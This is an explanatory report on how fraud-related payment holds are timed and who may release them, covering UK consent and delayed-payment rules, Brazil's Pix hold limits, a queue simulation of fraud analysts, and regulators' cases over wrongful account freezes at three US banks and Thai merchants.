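An analyst who is able to release a payment may still not be free to do so. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a firm can commit a money-laundering offence if it handles money it suspects is the proceeds of crime. The Home Office's *Circular 008/2018* (2018) gives arranging a transfer of such money as an example of a prohibited act. To protect itself, the firm can report its suspicion and ask for consent before it acts. The National Crime Agency now prefers the term "defence against money laundering", because consent only protects the firm from prosecution for the act described in its request. Consent doesn't oblige the firm to make the payment or mean that the money is clean.

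The agency's UK Financial Intelligence Unit decides these requests, under the following timetable:

- The notice period lasts seven working days, starting on the first working day after the firm submits the request. The firm should not make the payment during this time unless the unit consents.
- If the unit hasn't replied by the end of the notice period, the firm has its defence and may proceed.
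- If the unit refuses, a moratorium of 31 calendar days starts on the day the firm receives the refusal. The unit can still consent during the moratorium, and otherwise the firm has its defence when the moratorium ends.
- A court can extend the moratorium. If investigators notify the firm that they have applied for an extension, the freeze continues until the court decides, even if the 31 days run out first.

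If a bank submits a request on a Monday with no public holidays coming up, the notice period ends on the Wednesday of the following week. If the unit refuses on that last day, the money can stay frozen for about 40 days from the request without any court involvement.

Most decisions come much sooner. Firms made 57,666 requests in the year to March 2025, according to the two totals in the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by a regulator of legal professionals, puts the average decision at 2.8 days. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports 151 applications to extend a moratorium, or about one for every 380 requests, which is twice as many applications as the year before. The 2.8-day average excludes any time the account was frozen before the firm sent its request.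 A bank that takes two weeks to decide whether it is suspicious has already delayed the customer for longer than the typical decision does.

The regime kept a record £382.6 million from suspected criminals in 2024–25, according to CILEx Regulation. This figure doesn't measure how many honest customers also waited.

These rules don't apply to every suspected fraud. The house buyer's £180,000 is her own legitimate money. If her bank fears that she is about to send it to a criminal, the National Crime Agency won't consider a request for consent, because the money becomes criminal property only once it reaches the fraudster's account. The bank must decide for itself whether to release the payment. It may need consent if it suspects that the £180,000 came from crime. A bank that finds stolen money in a mule account may also need consent before it lets the account holder move the money.

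The Act doesn't always require a full account freeze either. A bank can usually keep operating an account without consent if the suspected criminal property is worth less than £3,000. It can also ring-fence a larger sum. If a customer has £20,000 and the bank suspects £5,000 of it, the bank can let the customer spend money as long as the balance never falls below £5,000. The bank still has to report its suspicion, and neither exemption covers terrorist financing. When either exemption applies, a bank that freezes the whole balance may be doing so for convenience or out of caution.

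Once the firm has made a request, correcting a mistake becomes harder. The firm can withdraw the request if new information removes the suspicion during the notice period and the unit hasn't yet decided. After a refusal, the firm can no longer withdraw. It can send the new facts to the unit and ask for a review, but an analyst who lifts the freeze before the unit answers risks committing an offence. A request also restricts refunds. The agency doesn't think a firm needs consent just to return money to a victim of crime, but once the money is subject to a pending or refused request, the unit must accept a change to that request before the firm pays the victim.

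### What staff may tell the customer

Tipping-off rules make it harder to clear up a mistaken suspicion. After a firm has reported a customer, staff should not discuss the report with anyone if this could prejudice an investigation. The National Crime Agency won't suggest what to say to a customer who demands an explanation, and refers firms to their supervisors or lawyers. If a firm worries that asking a customer where the money came from would be a tipping-off offence, the agency cannot protect it.

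This silence is meant to stop a real criminal from moving other money or destroying evidence. An innocent customer can't tell it from ordinary bad service, and won't know which document would settle the matter. If investigators apply to extend the moratorium, they must tell the customer at least two business days before the hearing, and the customer can then address the court. By then the money may have been frozen for more than a month.

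### Authority held by another organisation

An analyst may also work for a company that doesn't have the authority to decide on a release. Under Microsoft's roles, the payment processor keeps the Fraud Manager role for its own staff, and the merchant's Fraud Supervisor gets only the functions that the processor delegates. Outsourced review teams can be in a similar position if the client keeps release authority. This makes some sense when the client bears the loss from a wrong release. However, when the contractor's analyst has the evidence but only the client can release the payment, correcting a mistaken freeze requires action from both companies, which may have different working hours.

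Sometimes a public authority has to approve the release. Only designated officers in the UK Financial Intelligence Unit can decide a consent request, so neither the bank nor a police officer who is satisfied that the customer is innocent can grant one. If a court has frozen the money, the unit's consent doesn't help, because the National Crime Agency can't override a court order. The bank has to ask the court or the prosecuting authority what the order permits. Keeping the decision with an outside authority prevents a bank from releasing suspected criminal money to please a valuable customer. But if that authority is slow or hard to reach, the bank can do little except pass on the customer's complaint. Authority was also held elsewhere when Bank of America froze benefit cards and when accounts were frozen in Thailand.

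### Weighing the restriction

The best argument for restricting release authority is that a wrong release is usually final, because a criminal can move a large transfer on within minutes. A wrongful freeze is easier to fix, since a supervisor can lift it the same afternoon. Criminals can also bribe an analyst cheaply or coach a victim to sound convincing, and an analyst on the phone with a desperate customer will find it hard to refuse. Having a second person decide, away from the call, delays an honest customer's payment by a few hours but might save someone else's life savings.

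The best argument against requiring a second review is that most of the people it delays are honest. At the illustrative rates used for Pix, 19 in 20 stopped payments were genuine, and the share should be higher among those an analyst has examined and wants to release. The supervisor often reads the same alert and notes. Unless the second review uses better evidence, or the first analyst was corrupt or careless, it only adds a delay, and a few hours can be enough for someone to lose the house they are buying.

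The amount largely determines which case is stronger. Suppose that 0.5% of the payments analysts want to release are fraudulent, that a supervisor catches 40% of these, and that the extra wait costs each honest customer £5. For every 500 payments, the second review then stops one fraud and costs honest customers about £2,490 in total. It is worthwhile if the average fraud it stops would have cost more than that. It is plainly not worthwhile for a £60 purchase, so the analyst should be able to release the payment alone. For a £180,000 transfer, it is worthwhile even if the wait costs each honest buyer £300, but not if it makes the buyer miss the completion date.

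## Time limits on holds and the queue for review

A second review takes time, and so does the first when many alerts are waiting. A hold therefore needs a time limit and a default outcome for payments still undecided when the limit is reached. Without them, a payment at the back of the queue could stay frozen indefinitely, which can be worse for the customer than a refusal.

The default outcome when a hold expires can matter more than who has release authority. If undecided payments go through, the house buyer's £180,000 reaches her solicitor when the limit expires, even though the analyst has no release button. If undecided payments fail, somebody with release authority must act in time for hers to go through.

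### Limits on Pix payments

A Pix payment normally has to settle within 40 seconds. If the payer's institution suspects fraud, Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual de Tempos do Pix* gives it up to 30 minutes to authorise an order sent between 8:00 and 20:00 on a business day, and up to 60 minutes at all other times. The time starts when the institution receives the order, so time the alert spends in a queue counts towards the limit. The institution must notify the payer and let them cancel the payment during the review, so a scam victim who has second thoughts can stop it without waiting for an analyst.

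The manual's rule on these holds sets only their maximum length. According to Zeimarani and colleagues, the institution can pay or refuse during the hold, and if it does neither before the hold ends, the payment settles by default. Settlement is final, so missing the deadline has the same effect as deciding to release the payment.

The central bank also sets speed targets for sending ordinary Pix payments, with a median of 0.9 seconds, but it excludes suspicious payments given extended time. Holding too many payments therefore doesn't make an institution's measured speed any slower.

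The recipient's institution has much longer. If it suspects fraud, it can place a precautionary block of up to 72 hours on an incoming payment. Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix* allows it to return the blocked money without the account holder's approval. Mercado&Consumo reported that when the central bank introduced the block in 2021, it covered only individuals' accounts, and the institution had to tell the recipient about it. Since February 2026 the block has also covered businesses, so an honest shop can now lose the use of a customer's payment for three days.

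In September 2025, Banco Central do Brasil added a rule that requires an institution to reject a payment, rather than queue it for review, if it has a well-founded suspicion that the receiving account is involved in fraud.

For some crypto transfers, Brazil has set a minimum hold instead of a maximum. From January 2027, under Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 584* (2026), firms must wait 24 hours after receiving a customer's funds before sending crypto to a foreign provider or to a wallet the customer controls directly. The rule applies to amounts above US$10,000, counted per transfer or per day, and to smaller transfers that the firm flags under its own risk criteria. After the 24 hours, the firm must release or reject the transfer.

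The firm may release a frozen transfer before the 24 hours are up, but only with a documented decision that gives reasons. If a later review finds that the early release was improper, the firm must also document how it corrected its internal controls. Waiting the full 24 hours requires no justification, so an analyst who is already sure that a transfer is genuine has a reason to leave it frozen until the next day.

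### Delayed payments in the UK

Since 30 October 2024, a UK firm that suspects fraud by someone other than the payer has been able to delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*, a note by the law firm CMS, describes this as a delay of up to a further 72 hours. The power covers sterling payments within the UK, but not card payments that the payee initiates.

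The firm must have reasonable grounds for its suspicion by the end of the business day after it receives the order. The FCA interprets this as more than speculation but less than knowledge, based on objective facts. The firm should consider the circumstances of the individual payment, its own intelligence and the results of its fraud software. An unusual payment is not sufficient grounds, since even customers with stable habits sometimes make one, and many others have erratic habits for good reasons. A risk score can support the suspicion, but if the score is high only because the payment is unusual, the firm should look for other evidence before using the longer delay.

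Suppose the house buyer orders her payment on a Wednesday and the purchase is due to complete on Friday. The bank has until the end of Thursday to establish reasonable grounds. If it does, it can hold the money until the end of the following Tuesday. A hold within the legal limit can therefore make her miss the completion date.

The FCA allows the firm to delay the payment only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. Once the firm has established that it should pay, it must do so at once, and it may not have a policy of waiting until the fourth day. The guidance addresses the firm as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether an analyst's conclusion is enough when the firm's own rules require a supervisor to confirm it. A firm could argue that it has not established that it should pay until the supervisor agrees, but the extra time seems unnecessary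 if the supervisor only rereads the same notes.

The firm must also tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and any information or action it needs from them. It must do this as soon as possible, and no later than the end of the next business day. The FCA wants the notice to explain the risk in terms the payer can understand. This may help a scam victim recognise the fraud, and an honest customer can see from it what evidence to send. The firm should not send the notice if it has come to suspect that the payer is complicit or if the law forbids it.

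The firm has to pay or refuse by the end of the fourth business day. During the FCA's consultation, some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious but had found no further evidence. The delay doesn't add any grounds for refusal, so a firm that can't meet the usual conditions for refusing has to send the money, even if it is still suspicious.

The FCA expects firms to record the grounds for each delay, its length and whether they eventually made the payment. These records could provide some of the missing evidence on wrongful holds. But the share of delayed payments that firms later complete would only roughly measure false positives, because some of the payers will have been scam victims who insisted on going ahead.

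The four-day limit doesn't apply to incoming money. In the FCA's view, the recipient's firm may delay making money available if releasing it would breach the Proceeds of Crime Act or the Terrorism Act, or if circumstances outside the firm's control prevent it from finding out whether release would do so. The FCA expects the firm to assess this as quickly as practicable but sets no fixed limit like Brazil's 72 hours.

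### Orders rejected without review

A Bank of America fraud tool for merchants uses the opposite default to Pix. If one of the merchant's rules sends an order to review and the merchant neither accepts nor rejects it within 30 days, the tool automatically rejects it, according to Bank of America's *Fraud Management FAQ* (2025). The authorisation for the customer's payment can expire sooner, so the merchant may have much less time to decide.

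Thirty days is enough to clear most backlogs, so an order is more likely to expire because nobody is checking the queue. The tool's rules and thresholds are on by default, so a small shop that has never opened it could lose genuine orders this way. Even if all the shop's staff have permission to accept orders, that doesn't help if they don't know any are waiting.

### How a queue outgrows its limit

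Suppose that a bank has five analysts and each case takes six minutes. Together they clear 50 alerts an hour. If 60 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 10 an hour, and with no time limit 30 cases are waiting after three hours. A new alert then waits 30/50 of an hour, or 36 minutes, before anyone opens it. Under a 30-minute limit, it would expire first. In general, if a alerts arrive each hour and the team can clear only c, the wait after t hours is

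t(a − c)/c hours.

An analyst has to open an alert within 24 minutes of its arrival to finish a six-minute review before the limit, and the wait reaches 24 minutes after two hours. If the analysts keep taking the oldest alert first, every alert that arrives after the first two hours will expire before they can finish reviewing it, even though they never stop working. If they skip any alert with less than six minutes left, they can still finish 50 out of every 60. The difference would be less extreme with real cases, which vary in length, but the order of work can matter as much as the number of staff.

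A bank can also have enough analysts on average but not at the right times. Suppose that 80 alerts an hour arrive during the 12 daytime hours and 20 an hour during the 12 nighttime hours. Five analysts can clear the average of 50 an hour. If five work around the clock, they fall short by 30 alerts in each daytime hour, so about 360 of the day's 1,200 alerts expire, and at night they have little to do. Eight analysts during the day and two at night would work the same total hours and could keep up with both rates. A real team would also need some spare capacity, because alerts don't arrive evenly within each hour.

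### A simulation of review on Pix

Zeimarani and colleagues built PixSim to study this problem and what happens to the money after a fraud settles. A full-scale run simulates 1.08 million accounts making about 36 million payments in 30 days. It includes scams, account takeovers and networks of mule accounts, which they modelled on a case from the central bank. In that case, the first mules forwarded the money two to four minutes after it arrived, and the criminals moved R$863,000 through four steps in under five hours. Because the money moves so quickly, claims made after settlement recover little. With no intervention, victims in the simulation lost about 78% of the money.

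The software scores each simulated payment, and a policy then lets the payment through, blocks it or holds it for an analyst. The main policies are:

- Pass all: every payment goes through.
- Budget threshold: payments above a cutoff go to analysts, up to an hourly maximum.
- Threshold plus block: payments above one cutoff go to analysts, and the system refuses those above a second, higher cutoff without review.
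- Capacity-aware: payments above a cutoff go to analysts, and the cutoff rises as the queue gets longer.

Analysts take alerts in order of arrival. A review takes a median of six minutes, and if the hold expires before the analyst decides, the payment settles. Analysts refuse 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of social-engineering scams, in which the victim has authorised the payment. They also wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments.

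Zeimarani and colleagues took some of the model's values from published sources, fitted four to Brazilian data for 2025 and assumed the rest. They checked the fitted values on new random runs, then fixed them and ran the full model. In the model, the claims mechanism recovered 9.6% of the contested money, compared with 9.0% in reality. The model was less accurate for February to April 2026, when the rules and the mix of cases were changing. It gave 11.4%, but the actual figure was 14.2%. These checks support the part of the model that deals with stolen money after settlement, but they don't test how fast or how accurately analysts work. The researchers found no public data on how long a review takes, and they assumed both that time and the analysts' accuracy. All the staffing results depend on those assumptions.

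When analysts were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the alerts under threshold plus block expired. Matching staffing to the pattern of payments cut this to 2% with the same total hours, and cut the share of victims' money lost from about 27% to 12%. Staff would have to accept different shifts, but the bank would not need another analyst or a better model.

The next table shows the results for smaller teams under the same alert threshold. Each figure is an average over the same ten random runs. On average, the workload would keep five analysts fully busy.

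| Analysts | Threshold plus block: alerts expired | Threshold plus block: victims' money lost | Capacity-aware: alerts expired | Capacity-aware: victims' money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 18% | 1% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | 12% | 32% |

With five analysts, capacity equals average demand, but 19% of the alerts under threshold plus block still expire because they arrive unevenly. Three analysts have enough time for about 60% of the work, so a simple shortage would leave 40% of alerts unreviewed, but the actual figure is 77%. The likely reason, as in the earlier example, is that analysts who work in order of arrival spend much of their time on alerts that expire before the review is finished.

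Over twenty runs, threshold plus block lost 10 percentage points less of the victims' money than the capacity-aware policy with a full team of six analysts, and about the same amount with three. It does better with a full team because it stops the highest-scoring payments without using any analyst time. An early result suggested that the capacity-aware policy was better with four analysts, but ten further runs did not confirm it.

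These losses assume that every institution in Brazil uses the same policy, so if one bank misses the victim's payment, another may still stop the mule from forwarding the money. A bank that adopts a policy alone can't count on this. With three analysts, threshold plus block stopped 24% of the victims' money at the first payment, while the capacity-aware policy stopped 40%. A short-staffed bank acting alone may therefore have more reason to adjust its threshold to the queue than the table suggests.

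These results all depend on the assumed review time. If a real review takes twelve minutes instead of six, a team of six is about as stretched as the team of three in the simulation. The model also assumes that a hold does the customer no harm if the payment is eventually released. That is fairly reasonable for a 30-minute hold on Pix, but not for a four-day hold on a house purchase.

Raising the threshold when the queue grows is also not always safe. When Zeimarani and colleagues made the scoring model less accurate, many payments received scores close to the maximum. The capacity-aware policy could not raise its cutoff above 0.999, so it kept sending these payments to analysts. At one level of accuracy, 99% of its alerts expired and victims lost almost as much as with no fraud control. With the least accurate model, threshold plus block refused about 423,000 legitimate payments in 20 days,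 and the harm to those customers was several times the value of all the fraud at stake.

### Whom each default protects

When staff are short, automatic release protects honest payers, but fraud victims lose more money. In PixSim's runs under threshold plus block, cutting the team from six analysts to three reduced the number of legitimate payments wrongly refused in 20 days from 404 to 127, because analysts reached fewer alerts. The share of victims' money lost rose from 12% to 32%.

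Automatic refusal stops the fraudulent payments that automatic release would let through, but it also stops the legitimate ones. Suppose 100 alerts expire and 5 of them are for fraudulent payments. At the earlier values of 1,000 for a missed fraud and 50 for stopping a legitimate payment, automatic release costs 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 and automatic refusal costs 95 × 50 = 4,750. The totals are almost the same, but the cost of release falls on victims, or on the bank if it refunds them, while the cost of refusal falls mostly on honest customers. If only 2 of the 100 were fraudulent, release would cost 2,000 and refusal 4,900.

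As with the threshold, a bank's preferred default depends on who bears the loss. A bank that must refund victims has a reason to prefer refusal, while a bank with no such duty can save money on analysts under automatic release and leave the losses with victims. On Pix, banks can't choose the default, so they can't opt for refusal, but they may still be tempted to save on analysts at victims' expense.

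An honest customer can try again after a refusal, but the second attempt may trigger the same alert, and a house buyer may not have time to try again. Refusal doesn't always protect a scam victim either. Respondents to the FCA's consultation pointed out that a victim who trusts the criminal may send the money through another firm. The FCA confirmed that firms may use the delay to try to talk the customer out of paying, which might work better than a refusal with no explanation.

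Automatic release also gives criminals a reason to attack when the queue is long. They could send many suspicious payments at once, knowing that those the analysts don't reach will settle. PixSim doesn't model criminals who plan around the queue, but it includes a test with five times the usual amount of fraud and the same six analysts. In that test, every policy that intervened stopped only 9% to 16% of the victims' money before settlement.

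When a bank automatically releases payments after their holds expire, later complaints help show how many were fraudulent. This gives the bank some evidence of its error rate, because no analyst chose which payments to release. The payments come mostly from busy periods, when fraud may be more or less common, so they aren't a random sample. If the bank automatically refuses the payments instead, it doesn't get this evidence.

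## Cases in which wrongly frozen money could not be released

A hold on a Pix payment ends when its time limit runs out, even if nobody has reviewed the payment. The account freezes that three large US banks imposed between 2011 and 2021 lasted until somebody acted, and many customers waited weeks or months for their money. Merchants in Thailand had a similar problem in 2025, though it usually lasted days.

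Most of the evidence on the US banks comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces consumer finance law. It published its findings in consent orders, which are enforcement orders issued with the bank's agreement. The banks neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states on prepaid debit cards. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, identity thieves targeted legitimate cardholders, and other criminals who were already receiving benefits filed false claims of theft to get more money.

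When a cardholder reports a theft, US law requires the bank to investigate, normally within ten business days. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America, the bank's investigations until late September 2020 could include comparing the place of the transaction with the customer's home and habits, checking footage from its cash machines, and contacting the cardholder.

On 28 September 2020, after a surge in claims, the bank stopped taking these steps for any claim that met at least one of three indicators in a new automated filter. It rejected those claims automatically and froze the accounts. The CFPB did not name the indicators in its order.

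The customer's own report of a theft caused the filter to freeze the card. A cardholder who reported $500 stolen might not get it back and could also lose access to the remaining benefits.

No analyst examined the rejected claims. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require "a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would sometimes be wrong. The filter also let the bank reject claims at once, so it could easily meet the ten-day deadline for claims. That deadline did not apply to the freeze, which could continue for months.

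The CFPB counted about 188,000 claims that the bank wrongly rejected on the filter's result alone. It did not publish how many claims the filter rejected correctly, which is needed to calculate the filter's precision, or how many genuine claims it let through, which is needed to calculate its false-positive rate.

The bank also ran the filter on old claims. In California, it reversed its decisions on more than 11,000 claims that it had already investigated and paid, based on the filter's results, and took the money back. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for customers who asked it to reconsider.

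### Who could lift the freeze

The bank refused to accept new benefit payments into a frozen account, so the loss grew every week. Someone who had $600 on the card and was due $300 a week would be without $2,400 after six weeks.

Until 17 March 2021, the bank generally required Californians to verify their identity again with the Employment Development Department, the state agency that runs unemployment insurance, rather than with the bank. Bank staff had met agency staff dozens of times that summer but did not tell them about the filter before switching it on.

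The agency was already overwhelmed. In July 2020, it had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or almost 4,800 calls each. In August, the month before the freezes began, it answered and resolved only 1% of calls. If every call had a separate 1% chance of success, a customer would need 100 calls on average, and 60% of customers would still have no answer after 50. The odds may have been different by the autumn, but the CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the agency could not quickly verify the people the bank was about to send there.

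Many customers did not know what had happened to their accounts. The bank did not mention the freeze in its letters rejecting their claims. From December 2020, the bank sent a separate letter several days after freezing an account, but some customers never received one. Customers spent hours a day on the phone trying to find out how to get their money back. Some of the bank's staff and outside call-centre agents wrongly told them that the state had ordered the freeze.

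Between 4 October and 2 December 2020, the bank also failed to freeze accounts as it had intended when the filter rejected claims. It discovered this and froze the accounts on about 17 December, except where it had reversed the rejection or was still considering a request to do so. Some customers therefore lost access to their benefits more than ten weeks after the filter had flagged them. The CFPB's order doesn't compare fraud losses with and without the freezes, which would have helped show how much fraud they prevented.

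The bank made one exception to the rule that Californians had to go through the state agency. It applied to customers who complained of particular hardship and whose complaints reached the bank's executives through a state or congressional representative, a legal aid group, a private lawyer or the media. The bank could therefore restore an account without the agency, but its own policy prevented this for most customers, and ordinary call-centre agents could not override it.

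Customers went weeks, sometimes months, without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility payments or ran up late fees and interest on other accounts. Others faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car.

### From a freeze to a block

On 18 March 2021, the bank replaced the freeze with what it called a block. A block also stopped every transaction, but the customer could now verify their identity directly with the bank, which then made the card usable again. The table compares the freeze and the block for customers in California.

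| | Freeze, until 17 March 2021 | Block, from 18 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any of three indicators | Any of three indicators |
| Transactions allowed | None | None |
| Where the customer verified their identity | State agency | Bank of America |
| Way around the state agency | A hardship complaint that reached executives | Not needed |
| Theft claim | Rejected automatically | Rejected automatically |

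The bank had not made the filter more accurate, so a genuine cardholder whose claim met one of the indicators still lost the use of the card. But the organisation that had blocked the card could now also unblock it. Improving release authority can therefore help wrongly flagged customers even when the number of false positives stays the same.

An identity check had a good chance of exposing a criminal who had obtained the card in someone else's name. If the cardholder was who they claimed to be but had lied about a theft, the bank could reject the claim, though it would have had much less reason to withhold benefits that the state had decided to pay.

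Until 8 June 2021, the bank kept rejecting theft claims solely because of the filter, so a customer who passed the identity check got the card back but not the stolen money. The CFPB also required compensation for wrongly flagged customers whose cards the bank had blocked. It did not report how long the blocks lasted, so how much time the new procedure saved is unknown.

### Penalties and the ban on filter-only freezes

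In July 2022, the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million. The same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, announced a separate $125 million penalty. Together, the fines come to about $1,200 for each of the 188,000 claims, although they were also for other failings, such as the long waits to report a theft. From September to December 2020, cardholders nationwide waited more than an hour on average to reach the only department that could take a claim by phone.

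The bank also had to pay compensation, which the CFPB estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. Customers were to receive the value of their wrongly rejected claims and a lump sum for the financial harm caused by the time without access. Anyone with evidence of a larger loss could ask an independent administrator for more. This compensation is broader than what the FCA expects UK firms to pay for delayed payments.

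The bank paid for some of the harm caused by the freezes through fines and compensation, but only after regulators had investigated, almost two years after it introduced the filter. Until then, it had little commercial reason to consider this harm. Cardholders in California could not move their benefit cards to a competitor, because Bank of America had an exclusive contract with the state. Each rejected claim also saved the bank a refund.

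The CFPB's order bans the bank from freezing an unemployment-benefit card account or rejecting a theft claim solely because of an automated fraud filter's result. The bank must let Californians verify their identity directly with it, including at a branch. It can still send a customer to the state agency if the agency has disqualified the person or asked for the freeze, or if the agency or the law requires that the agency verify the person's identity.

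The requirements for claims are stricter than those for freezes. When it investigates a claim, the bank must reasonably consider all relevant information, including its own records. For a freeze, the order prohibits the bank from relying on the filter alone but doesn't specify what else it must examine. The bank might arguably comply by having an employee glance at the filter's result and confirm it.

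*BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reports that the OCC ended its order in June 2026. The CFPB's order has a term of at least five years, so it will last until at least July 2027 unless the agency ends it sooner.

### U.S. Bank's identity checks

Customers can wait a month for a bank to lift a freeze even when the bank has kept the power to do so. U.S. Bank paid unemployment benefits for at least 19 states and the District of Columbia on its own prepaid card. In the summer of 2020, it expanded its criteria for freezing accounts on suspicion of fraud. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) against the bank, it then froze the accounts of tens of thousands of people who were entitled to their benefits.

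U.S. Bank checked these customers' identities itself, so its procedure resembled Bank of America's later block. But the check often did not work. In August 2020, the bank told its call-centre agents that customers had to fax a valid government ID, a Social Security card and a 2019 tax document. Customers could also send documents through the website. The bank was slow to review them, rejected some as blurry or illegible, and sometimes gave incomplete or incorrect advice about what to fix. Customers who faxed their documents often had to send them all several times.

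On about 28 September, the bank introduced a phone tool that let customers upload photos of their ID and of themselves. For the first few weeks, the bank told agents to offer the tool only to customers whose accounts it had frozen under certain criteria. It changed this instruction in late October, but agents still told some customers to use the fax until at least mid-November.

The phone tool was also unreliable. In the bank's data from 7 December 2020, half of the submissions failed. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of failing, one customer in eight would fail three times in a row. The true share could well have been higher, since a worn ID card or a poor phone camera is likely to cause the same problem each time. The bank did not give customers immediate feedback on their submissions until March 2021.

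Failed submissions also created a backlog, which grows by the same formula as a queue of alerts. If a bank freezes 1,000 genuine customers' accounts a day and can clear only 600, then after 30 days 12,000 customers are waiting, and the next one will wait 20 days. A change to the criteria can expand automatic freezing in an afternoon, but the bank can't hire and train people to check documents that quickly.

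Some customers passed the check, which released their accounts, but then had them frozen again. The CFPB found that this continued until January 2021. Passing the check evidently did not exempt an account from the same fraud controls.

Eligible customers whose accounts the bank froze between August and November 2020 waited an average of a month or longer to regain access. Customers whose accounts it froze between December and March still waited several weeks on average. The CFPB treated the bank's failure to provide an adequate and timely way to regain access as the unfair practice. It did not conclude that the freezing criteria were unlawful, whereas at Bank of America it objected to freezing accounts based on the filter's result alone.

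The December 2023 order barred U.S. Bank from demanding identity documents unless it could process them promptly and give customers accurate instructions. It also required the bank to keep testing whether its checks worked. The CFPB fined the bank $15 million and required it to set aside $5.7 million for the people affected. The OCC imposed another $15 million penalty, as Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Bancorp Fined $36 Million for Frozen Unemployment Accounts* reported.

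The CFPB's order was due to last until at least December 2028, but the agency ended it in September 2025. The *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) notes that the bank had paid the penalty and compensation and had taken steps to make the required changes. It also waives any alleged failure to comply. Banking Dive listed this order among several that the agency ended ahead of schedule that year. The termination is therefore weak evidence that the identity checks now work well.

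### Wells Fargo's whole-account freezes

From at least 2011 until October 2016, an automated system at Wells Fargo flagged accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit, and employees reviewed the alerts. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo, if the bank came to believe that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts.

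Suppose a customer has $3,000 from her salary in the bank and deposits a $200 cheque that looks suspicious. The bank could hold the $200 and let her use the rest. Under Wells Fargo's usual practice, she would have lost access to all $3,200, along with any savings she kept there.

These customers could not use their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed their accounts and returned it. The CFPB did not describe any procedure that let customers keep an account by showing that the deposit was genuine. It also did not say whether the employees who reviewed the alerts had the authority to lift a freeze.

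More than one million customers were affected, but some of the suspect deposits were presumably fraudulent, so this is not a count of false positives. The CFPB did not publish how many deposits were fraudulent. It objected to how much money was frozen, because even a correct suspicion about one cheque did not usually justify withholding the customer's salary.

There can be good reasons to freeze a whole account, because someone who knowingly pays in a bad cheque may pay in another or withdraw the money before the bank discovers the cheque is worthless. The CFPB's December 2022 order therefore still allows Wells Fargo to block all withdrawals and deposits when this is reasonable and appropriate to prevent fraud. But if a hold on the single deposit, or another smaller restraint, is reasonable and sufficient to prevent further fraud, the bank must use that instead. Wells Fargo had already changed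 its practice before the CFPB issued the order.

The bank was providing over $160 million in compensation for the freezes, and the CFPB required at least $150 for each affected customer or group of joint owners. A flat sum compensates people who could never document their losses, but $150 may be far too little for someone who missed a rent payment and more than enough for someone who had another account.

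The CFPB also fined Wells Fargo $1.7 billion for all the misconduct in the order, including wrongful car repossessions and errors in handling mortgages. The agency did not publish a separate amount for the freezes. Wells Fargo announced in January 2025 that the order had ended (Reuters, 2025). The order would have expired under its terms by December 2025 at the latest.

### Merchants' accounts in Thailand

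In September 2025, efforts to trace stolen money in Thailand led to freezes on the accounts of ordinary merchants. If someone spends money from a mule account in a shop, investigators who follow the money reach the shopkeeper. In the payment records, an honest sale can look much like a transfer to another mule.

The merchant's bank could not release the money alone, even if it knew that the account belonged to a noodle shop with years of small daily sales, because the suspension depended on an investigation outside the bank. Lifting a suspension had taken three to seven days. After merchants complained, the authorities moved to cut this to between four hours and one working day, and to limit the suspension to the suspect amount.

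Limiting a suspension to the suspect amount matters a great deal to a small business. Suppose a shop has 40,000 baht in its account, including 200 baht it unknowingly accepted from a mule for a meal. If the bank suspends the whole account, the owner can't pay suppliers. If it suspends only the 200 baht, the owner can use the other 39,800 while the investigation continues.

Some merchants responded by refusing transfers and asking for cash, understandably, since a shop can't check where each customer's money came from. If one incoming payment in 50,000 came from a mule account and led to a freeze, a shop that takes 300 payments a day would have its account frozen about twice a year. If each freeze lasted five days, the shop would lose access for about ten days a year, compared with about two if each lasted one day. Slow releases can therefore affect how people pay, even among merchants whose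 accounts are never frozen.

Reports at the time put the number of frozen accounts at three million, but this figure is unconfirmed. A total would include both real mule accounts and those of honest merchants, so it would need a breakdown to show how many were wrongly frozen.

### How far the cases can be generalised

In all of these cases, freezing money was much easier than releasing it. Bank of America's filter could automatically reject a claim and freeze an account, but a Californian had to reach an agency employee to get this reversed. U.S. Bank could freeze accounts under new criteria faster than it could read the faxes that followed. In Thailand, a payment of any size could trigger a suspension that took days to lift. The delays depended largely on staffing and procedures, so they did little to distinguish honest customers from criminals.

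The banks failed in different ways. Bank of America gave up a power to release money that it could have used, while U.S. Bank could not use its power reliably. Wells Fargo's main mistake was freezing too much. Requiring that every analyst be able to release frozen money would not have prevented all of these failures, because no analyst was examining the rejected claims at Bank of America, and somebody at U.S. Bank would still have had to read the documents.

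None of the three US orders describes an analyst who recognised a mistake but lacked permission to correct it. That may have happened at these banks, but the CFPB was assessing how the banks treated customers and did not examine each employee's permissions. The orders are therefore strong evidence that freezing money without a working process for releasing it can do serious harm, but only indirect evidence about analysts who can't act on their own conclusions.

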